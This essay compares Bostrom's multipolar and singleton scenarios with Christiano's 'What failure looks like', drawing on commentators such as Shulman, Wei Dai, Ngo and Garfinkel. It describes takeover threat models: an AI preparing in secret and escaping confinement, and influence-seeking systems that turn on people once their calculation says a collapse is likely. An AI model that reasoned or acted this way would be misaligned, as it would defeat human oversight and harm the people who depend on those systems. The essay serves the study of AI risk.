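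In the other path, organizations grow until one of them controls everything. Large human organizations waste effort on office politics, supervision and employees who pursue their own interests. Shulman argued that competition among emulations would favor "superorganisms", groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Most would consist of copies of one emulation. A group could put a candidate through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations before copying it, and the copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted apart.

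Copies of a single mind would share its weaknesses as well as its loyalties. Bostrom replies that a group could start with a versatile person and train one copy as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer (p. 179). A superorganism is a group whose members are all committed to the same goal, so they don't have to be copies. Anyone who could reliably give many machines the same goal could build one, but that requires at least a partial solution to the control problem.

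A state could staff its army, police and civil service with such workers. Bostrom quotes Shulman's suggestion that there might be one loyal copy to watch every other resident (p. 180). Shulman thought a government could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. Bostrom expects the immediate effect to be a consolidation of power, perhaps in fewer hands. He also discusses a third possibility, that rival powers might form a singleton by treaty.

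One reader commenting on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* thought a major justification for the book's focus on singletons was the chance that a multipolar world would soon become unipolar. If that is right, the multipolar scenarios in chapter 11 only postpone the question of who rules. Christiano can leave that question open, because in his account people have lost control whether or not any machine later defeats the others.

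### Outmatching people without outmatching every rival

Bostrom's takeover sequence (pp. 95–97) begins with a single AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers. The AI then prepares in secret, escaping confinement if necessary and acquiring money and computers, before it acts openly. *Superintelligence 8* notes that an ability such as hacking or strategic planning counts as one of Bostrom's "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined.

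In *What failure looks like*, people have already given automated systems the jobs of running companies, advising governments and enforcing the law, so the systems have no confinement to escape. No single system has to be more powerful than the rest of civilization, as long as the systems together affect society's course more than people do.

Automated systems can together defeat a reform even if each one is far weaker than the people who want it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people can put 100 units of effort into a reform, and that each of 1,000 automated systems can put one unit into supporting or resisting it. If 600 systems resist the reform and 400 support it, it loses by 600 units to 500. If the systems split evenly, it wins by 600 to 500, so people decide the outcome even though they supply only a small part of the total effort.

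The 2019 account therefore requires automated systems to have more combined power than people and to tend to push the same way on the questions that matter. Part I of "What failure looks like" gives a reason they would push the same way, since systems that pursue measurable proxies would tend to oppose any reform that lowered their scores. They wouldn't have to coordinate, just as landlords can oppose a land tax without coordinating.

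Competition then makes it hard for any country to withdraw, because Christiano expects a state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose a cautious country and its rival start with equal economies, and the cautious country grows by 3% a year while its rival grows by 10% (again, invented figures). The cautious country's economy will be about half the size of its rival's after ten years and about a quarter after twenty. Its citizens might be freer and better informed than the rival's, but they would find it harder to pay for an army that could protect their way of life.

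A country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead. With a four-month lead, it could pause for four months before a rival that kept going caught up. A close race makes it harder for one power to take over the world, but it also leaves everyone less time to be careful. The lack of a decisive strategic advantage, which looks like a protection in Bostrom's chapters on singletons, helps cause the failure in Christiano's scenario.

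Economic dependence would have a similar effect within a country. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant feared an AI that traded shares so well that it collected a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets and make people trade in person, on paper. People could do this to stop a single trader whose profits everyone resented. They would find it much harder if similar systems also ran the banks, the power grid and the hospitals, because shutting them all down would itself be a disaster.

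### Correlated automation failure

Dependence on this scale creates the conditions for a correlated automation failure. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 100 automated systems each have a 1% chance of failing in any given month. They could fail independently, or every failure could come from a single shared cause, such as a faulty update to software they all use.

| In one month | Independent failures | One shared cause |
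|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more systems fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

An engineer who tested the systems one at a time could not tell the two versions apart, because the result would be 1% in both. An official who watched all the systems together would probably think the second version safer, because in most months nothing would go wrong. There is about a 62% chance that four years would pass without a failure. During that time, the hospitals might stop keeping paper records and the power company might lay off its manual operators.

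Failures can also spread. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, one initial failure leads to about two in total. If each causes an average of 0.9 more, the total is about ten. Once the average exceeds one, failures can keep multiplying until no systems are left to affect. A society could push the average above one by connecting its systems a little more closely, without making any of them less reliable.

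In *What failure looks like*, an outside shock such as a war exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those they learned from, and they behave badly. This changes conditions for the others, which begin to fail as well. People panic and make matters worse. None of this requires a machine with a plan, and Christiano says the immediate consequences might look much like other breakdowns of complex systems.

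In Christiano's account, the influence-seeking systems survive the collapse. He expects them to change their behavior once recovery is no longer possible, because they would then gain more from controlling whatever comes afterward than from continuing to be useful.

Many systems could turn against people at once without an agreement, as another invented example shows. A system has 1% of all influence and expects to keep it by cooperating. Turning against people would leave it with 5% if society collapses and nothing if society survives. It therefore expects to gain by turning only if it thinks the chance of collapse is above 20%. In ordinary times the chance is far lower, so the system keeps cooperating. During a war the chance might rise past 20%, and other systems in the same position could make the same calculation. Each one that turned would raise the chance of collapse for the rest.

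Christiano worries that people may not respond to such a risk until they get a clear warning. Prevention may be expensive, and it is hard to measure how fragile a whole society has become. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for more protection.

### The debate about sudden jumps

Christiano had already explained in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) why he expected no sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, people will build and use slightly worse versions. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would transform the economy faster than anything in modern history.

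In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, who had studied the question at the Future of Humanity Institute, traced how arguments about AI risk had changed since Bostrom's book. He thought the book relied on a discontinuity, a jump in one system's capabilities, to support its claims that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI would probably make a treacherous turn. Adamczewski credited Christiano and Grace with an argument that did not assume this jump but still treated misalignment as the source of danger. In their version, AI systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose importance.

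Bostrom's six-month example fits this description only loosely. Its takeoff lasts a year with no single leap, yet the leader still wins because growth accelerates near the end. The EA Forum entry's reading list includes Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". Under *Superintelligence 7*, Kokotajlo also suggested that an AI's conquest might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Gradual progress makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely but does not rule one out.

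A harder question for Christiano is why people would not fix misaligned systems while those systems were still weak. A reader who summarized Adamczewski's work was not convinced that they would. The reader argued that even if people could see the problem early, it might not be easy to fix, and that a system that was "aligned enough" would still be worth using. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents that divided the world politically, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up, hoping that better AI would help.

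Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, put more weight on early warnings. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he questions whether one system is likely to make the massive jumps that the older arguments often involve. He suggests that the first AI able to do everything a person can do might arrive in a world already full of very capable systems. By then, people would probably have seen smaller failures, and some institutions would be in place to deal with them. He does not think this settles the matter, and points out that people saw climate change coming and still did not handle it well.

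Christiano also expects people to understand the danger in general terms before it is too late. He and Garfinkel differ more over whether people would act on that understanding. Garfinkel was somewhat sympathetic to the newer arguments, but said many of them consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. If those posts had been the whole case for AI as an existential risk, he would not have felt comfortable recommending that donors spend millions of dollars on addressing it. He still favored expanding work on AI safety.

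Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a more detailed story in his 2021 post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like". In it, companies automate their management, then most of their other work, and trade more and more with one another. By the time people agree that these companies no longer serve them, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. No company conquers the others, but together they gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch was concerned with the process as a whole, which would continue even if any one company dropped out, because competitors would take over its role.

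### Whether many systems would stay separate

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai doubted that the systems would remain separate for long. In his scenario, companies merge because AIs could avoid the coordination costs that limit human companies by combining their goals and becoming copies of one another. A country that banned such mergers might lose out to one that allowed them, until a single AI gained a decisive advantage over humanity and turned on it. This is close to Shulman's superorganisms, with competition between countries driving the mergers.

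Christiano did not want his argument to depend on mergers. He thought it important to describe failure under something like business as usual, so that readers could separate their doubts about whether there was any risk from their doubts about aggravating factors such as mergers, war or a fast takeoff. If Wei Dai is right, the world might pass through Christiano's scenario on its way to Bostrom's singleton, and people would have lost much of their control before the singleton formed.

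Richard Ngo, another commenter, made the opposite objection. The systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police one another and make society more robust. He compared them to today's world leaders, who could probably bring down the existing order if they all launched coups at once, but have no way to bind one another to such a plan.

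In the earlier example, a system with 4% of all influence would turn only if it put the chance of collapse above 80%, because it had so little to gain. Wei Dai replied that such systems might expect people to take back some of their influence. If the system expected to lose half of its 4%, it would turn once it put the chance of collapse above 40%. He also cited China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent warlords, as a correlated failure that happened without strong prior agreements.

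Ngo thought the outcome depended on how powerful each system was. Systems about as powerful as today's companies would struggle to coordinate a catastrophe if other systems opposed them, but systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. Wei Dai expected systems to become as powerful as countries eventually if alignment remained unsolved. He added that they might otherwise keep the peace because they expected to end up with most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad. Ngo also thought systems would probably become that powerful, but he was quite uncertain, partly because nobody knew how many of the powerful systems would be aligned or whether attack would be easier than defense.

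Shulman objected that partly aligned AI would quickly lead either to better alignment or to a nearly total loss of control. SoerenMind, who also commented on the post, questioned the first outcome and argued that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. Relying on these systems would be most plausible if people could check their solutions, but then supervising them would have been relatively easy in the first place. Christiano worries most about cases in which people can't check the answers.

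Christiano partly agreed with Shulman about the timing, since he allowed only about a year between a Part I failure and a robot takeover. He wrote that if people saw a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He acknowledged that Part I was misleading in this respect, especially its last sentence, about humans spreading through the stars.

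This concession weakens the contrast with Bostrom, since a year is a moderate takeoff on his scale. It also leaves less time for the smaller failures that Garfinkel hoped people would learn from. But the 2019 account still needs no decisive strategic advantage. Christiano expected people to lose before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because humanity is not united and there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. He was wary of describing the danger as such a war because that might make unity look like a solution, and he thought unity would only gain time.

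Ngo later reread the post to find examples of influence-seeking systems and became less convinced. He found the description of cascading failures too vague to show what the systems would be doing, or which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether the systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. The post does not answer these questions. If the systems needed to control the army, for instance, a country that kept human soldiers might survive even if everything else failed.

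## What each account counts as failure, and what would prevent it

A country that kept human soldiers while its automated systems failed might end up poor but still in charge of its own affairs. Whether that would count as failure depends on what people most stand to lose. In chapter 11, Bostrom mainly asks how well the inhabitants of a multipolar world would live, while Christiano asks in *What failure looks like* who would decide society's direction. They also look to different remedies.

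### Living well and being in charge

Bostrom judges a possible future by whether it would be good to live in, not by whether it would make fascinating fiction (p. 174). By that standard, many of the lives he describes would be bad. People scrape by on their savings and, to spend less on food, might take drugs that stunt their growth and slow their metabolism (p. 166). Digital minds might effectively be slaves. In the extreme case, a brilliant civilization would have no conscious inhabitants.

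Bostrom values the power to change course, but mainly because it could prevent suffering. He wants someone or something to be able to step in if the world drifts toward dystopia, and he would like people to have a way to end their own lives if living became worse than death (p. 171).

Christiano ends Part I with people who have lost "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory", though they may be richer than ever. He doesn't say whether the machines that do most of the thinking by then can suffer or enjoy anything.

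Two invented towns show how the standards differ. In the comfortable town, everyone is rich, healthy and content, but automated systems run the businesses, the council and the newspapers, and nothing the residents say or vote for has any effect. In the poor town, people barely get enough to eat, but they understand their situation and can change their laws.

If we judge by how well people live, the comfortable town succeeds for as long as the comfort lasts, and the poor town fails. By Christiano's standard, the comfortable town has already failed. Nothing in his argument makes the poor town a failure, though he would expect it to struggle to stay independent of richer neighbors. Its residents could still improve their lives, for example by agreeing to have fewer children, whereas residents of the comfortable town could do nothing if its systems stopped providing for them.

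Christiano also cares about control for its consequences. In 2021 he told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. If people wanted human flourishing and their AI systems wanted paperclips, he said, the future would be some compromise between the two, and a poor one for people if the machines were much more competent. The residents of the comfortable town may be happy today, but they have little say over the rest of the future.

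Bostrom had made a similar point in 2004. He considered a case in which beings with worthwhile lives survive forever in undiminished numbers but own an ever smaller share of the world's resources. He still called this a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more such lives. A shrinking share would matter much less to him if the competitors also had lives worth living. Christiano ends by picturing current human values as one weak force among many, but he does not say what the stronger forces would do with the universe.

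The standards for failure differ most clearly over digital workers. In one possible world, humans govern themselves well and their machines do exactly as they are told, but the machines are conscious and miserable. Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill with 49 years until its next break, when it will die (p. 171). He doesn't predict this, but he points out that such workers could greatly outnumber humans, so their welfare might be the most important thing about the outcome (p. 167). Christiano's post gives no reason to call this world a failure, since humans have kept control.

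Humans could also keep control and use it badly. In one scenario Wei Dai proposed in the comments on the post, groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs, and each builds its own version of utopia, some of which are terrible. In another, AIs permanently adopt a mistaken version of human values, perhaps to merge more easily with one another. Christiano thought aligned AI might help people deal with both problems, but he considered them separate from intent alignment and left them out of the post.

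Bostrom and Christiano also use the word "whimper" differently. Bostrom had made it one of his categories of existential risk in a 2002 article. In his 2004 paper, a world that ends in a whimper gradually loses everything people value, even as it grows more complex. In Christiano's whimper, people gradually lose their influence, but much of what they value may remain after that influence is gone.

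### Hanson on disowning descendants

Robin Hanson thinks people are too quick to condemn strange futures. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares such people to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. The parents may believe the child has betrayed their deepest values, when patriotism or opposition to smoking is only an opinion they adopted in support of those values. He advises the parents to study the child's life carefully before they judge it.

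Foragers often despised the way farmers lived, and farmers often despised industrial society. Hanson therefore expects people today to dislike much of what their descendants do. He asks them to learn what the inhabitants of an emulation economy would enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of the present. If people still want to disown these descendants after that, Hanson says he can't confidently call that choice wrong.

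The advice to listen to a society's inhabitants is good for a reader who recoils at the idea of a worker who exists for a single day, because the worker might not mind. But Bostrom's employers would choose workers who didn't mind, and might start each one from a saved state in which it had just had a holiday and heard a rousing speech (p. 169). Such a worker would praise its life even if it had lost friendship, art and everything else that Bostrom fears competition might remove. Listening would not help at all in a society without conscious members, because an unconscious system could describe its pride in its work without feeling any.

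Christiano has a similar difficulty judging a future in which our descendants are content. He told Filan that a society's values can change as it develops, so a society that has gone down a bad path is "by construction" happy with where it ends up. Nobody outside it can point out the mistake and let it try again. If he learned that humanity would reach very different views of what is good with AI than without it, he would not know which to trust, and both would scare him.

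People today may be in the same position. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses how the agricultural revolution produced a world that few people would have chosen. Hardly anyone now wants to give up farming, which supports Hanson's warning against hasty judgments. But the approval of people who grew up with farming is little evidence that the foragers who lost their land were wrong to object.

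In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects "genuine ambiguity" among intellectual elites about whether things are going well. The elites need not be foolish or corrupt to be unsure, because the evidence on health, income and reported happiness may be excellent. It is harder to observe whether people could still change course, because contented people have no reason to try. A comfortable town could learn something by ordering a change that its systems would oppose, such as shutting one of them down for a month, and seeing whether the order was carried out. It would have to do this while it could still survive the systems' failure to comply.

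### Steering evolution with a singleton

In 2004 Bostrom considered what people could do if competition would by default eliminate the kinds of life they valued. He used the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and keep up interests such as humor, friendship and art, and asked how a society might protect them from more efficient rivals.

Preventing such rivals from arising would probably not work. Even if digital minds copied themselves perfectly, they could change as they learned new skills or combined their mental modules in new ways. Some people alive today would also give up their leisure and make many copies of themselves if that helped them get ahead. Bostrom preferred to change the rewards: a government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and use the money to subsidize minds that did their own thinking. It would not have to eliminate the minds that outsourced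 theirs, which might do useful work.

Bostrom doubted that the free-market alternative to a tax, letting people who value such minds pay for them, would be enough. More efficient agents might steal from eudaemonic ones or influence the law in their own favor. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values over time, or have offspring who didn't share them. Even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would know that a single contribution made almost no difference, and might spend the money on something else.

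The tax has a cost, which an invented example makes clearer. In each of two countries, eudaemonic minds and minds that outsource their thinking start with half the wealth. Without a tax, the wealth of the eudaemonic minds grows by 6% a period and that of the outsourcers by 10%. One country taxes and subsidizes so that both grow by 8%, and the other does nothing. After 100 periods, as multiples of each country's total wealth at the start:

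| | Country with the tax | Country without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | 2,200 | 7,060 |
| Wealth of eudaemonic minds | 1,100 | 170 |
| Their share of the total | 50% | 2% |

The tax has left eudaemonic minds more than six times as wealthy as they are in the other country. But the other country has more than three times as much wealth overall, and it could spend some of that on an army. Bostrom concluded that selection would reappear at a higher level, between countries instead of within them. A government that foresaw this threat might drop the tax long before anyone invaded. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could keep the tax indefinitely.

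Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton would bring its own dangers, above all that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. *What is a Singleton?* stresses that a singleton need not be rigid or prone to micromanagement, as large human bureaucracies often are. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, so it is close to true by definition that only a singleton could solve this one. The harder question is whether people could create a singleton they would want to live under.

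Some participants in the reading group's discussion below *Superintelligence 18* reached a similar point by a different argument. One proposed treating a person and all their copies as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income. Anyone who made too many copies would have to support them, and other units would stay rich. Another participant asked how units that enjoyed their wealth would defend it against units that spent everything on competing by force, hacking, propaganda or politics. The first was assuming that a monopoly of power would enforce the rules, and the critic pointed out that such a monopoly is itself a singleton.

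Hear This Idea lists defensive advantage, alongside world government and strong global coordination, as something that might avoid this conclusion. Defensive advantage means that defending territory is much easier than taking it. If the country with the tax could hold off an army three times the size of its own, it could keep protecting its eudaemonic minds without ruling the world. No one knows whether future weapons will favor defenders, and a country that relied on this advantage would still lose most of the unclaimed resources in space to faster-growing rivals.

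### Unification by treaty

Near the end of chapter 11, Bostrom asks whether the powers in a multipolar world might agree to form a singleton (pp. 180–184). Such a treaty could prevent wars and arms races, guarantee everyone a decent standard of living, and protect both digital and biological minds from exploitation. Like the universal pension, the guarantee would require some control over population.

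The parties would first have to know that everyone was keeping the agreement. Two nuclear rivals might both prefer to disarm and still refuse, because each fears that the other will hide a few bombs. Bostrom is unsure whether advanced technology would make checking easier. Inspectors would have better tools, but digital minds could design a weapon and leave hardly any physical trace (p. 181). A reliable lie detector would help, but a leader might get around it by ordering her subordinates to cheat and to hide it from her, then having her own memory of the order erased before the inspectors arrived.

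If the parties could detect cheating but not deter it, they might create an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. Bostrom says this agency would in effect have to be a singleton (p. 182). The parties would have to trust it with their survival, and he suggests they could design its motives together.

The machines could also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Two people who could make a dollar by working together will make nothing if each insists on 60 cents. Some machines might be able to make irrevocable commitments and prove it. If one committed to accept no less than 99% of the gains, the others would have to choose between 1% and nothing (p. 183). They could protect themselves by committing first to reject unfair offers, so much would depend on who moved first. Bostrom hopes the parties would settle on some shared idea of fairness. If agreement were possible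 at all, he sees no clear reason why it should take long. If they failed to agree, they might fight until one side won, or fight forever.

In Bostrom's version, the negotiators might already be superintelligent, which would greatly improve their chances of designing a safe enforcement agency. But he expects the agency to serve the parties "that have a say in its construction" (p. 182). In Christiano's world, humans might take part in the negotiations in name only, with AI advisers that had their own purposes. The resulting treaty could work perfectly and give the advisers everything they wanted. To benefit, humans would need representatives they could trust, which requires having already solved much of the control problem.

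Bostrom ends the chapter with a similar point, writing that a multipolar world would leave the problem of controlling one's own AI unsolved and add problems of global coordination (p. 184). He then returns to the question of how to keep a single superintelligence safe.

### Intent alignment and less brittle machines

Christiano puts most of his hope in solving intent alignment. He told Filan to imagine a society with ten bad employees for every human. People who wanted to stop relying on these employees would find nobody else as efficient, and might not be sure whether things were going well. By the time they were sure, the employees might control the means of replacing them. It would be much easier to make AI systems trustworthy before handing over the work.

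He thinks people will probably manage this. In the interview he estimated that the possibility of misalignment makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, which already accounts for the chance that nothing goes wrong. He thought the worst failures would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, though they would probably not be quite as bad as a barren earth. If a typical failure destroyed 90% of that potential (a figure chosen here only for illustration), his estimate would imply a roughly 11% to 22% chance of failure.

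The post also mentions a large-scale effort to reduce society's dependence on brittle machines, which Christiano warns might be very expensive. A hospital could pay nurses to practice working without its automated systems, and a power company could keep engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand. This would make a correlated automation failure easier to survive. But each hospital would bear the full cost of its own precautions, while much of the benefit would go to others spared a wider collapse, so most would probably do too little unless a government required it. These backups would not help with systems that worked reliably but misled the people in charge.

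Intent alignment would not prevent the failures that worry Bostrom. A factory owner's perfectly aligned machines could still put his employees out of work, and could be conscious and unhappy. Aligned AI would give people a better chance of fixing these problems, for example by helping them check whether other countries were keeping a treaty. Whether the failures happened would then depend on what people wanted and whether competition left them free to act on it.

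### Whether competitors can slow down

Governments could try to agree on limits long before they had superintelligent negotiators. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls on countries to ban superintelligent AI to keep humans in control. He shares Christiano's concern with human control but relies on international coordination, as Bostrom does. Acting early would help in one respect, because human inspectors could look for large data centers, which are much harder to hide than the digital weapons designers Bostrom had in mind.

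Miotti's case rests on the claim that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is plainly true if the AI would certainly do so, but less clear if it only might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country values the present situation at 100, building superintelligence alone at 130, building it alongside a rival at 80, and being left behind at 40. If anyone builds it, there is some chance that everyone dies, an outcome the country values at 0.

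If the country trusts its rival to hold back, it will build only if it puts the chance of disaster below about 23%. If it expects its rival to build, it will build too, whatever the risk, since 80 is better than 40 and any disaster would strike it either way. A treaty would therefore work only if governments took the danger seriously and believed that others were complying. Both conditions could be difficult to meet, because Christiano expects informed people to disagree about how things are going and Bostrom expects cheating to be hard to detect.

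A short pause by one company is also a poor test of Christiano's prediction that states which slow down will fall behind. A leader can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead when it resumes, and it may have its own reasons for stopping, such as preventing an accident that would drive away customers. Stronger evidence against him would come from a company or state that kept to a pause while a rival overtook it, or from competitors that stopped together and let outsiders verify that they had.
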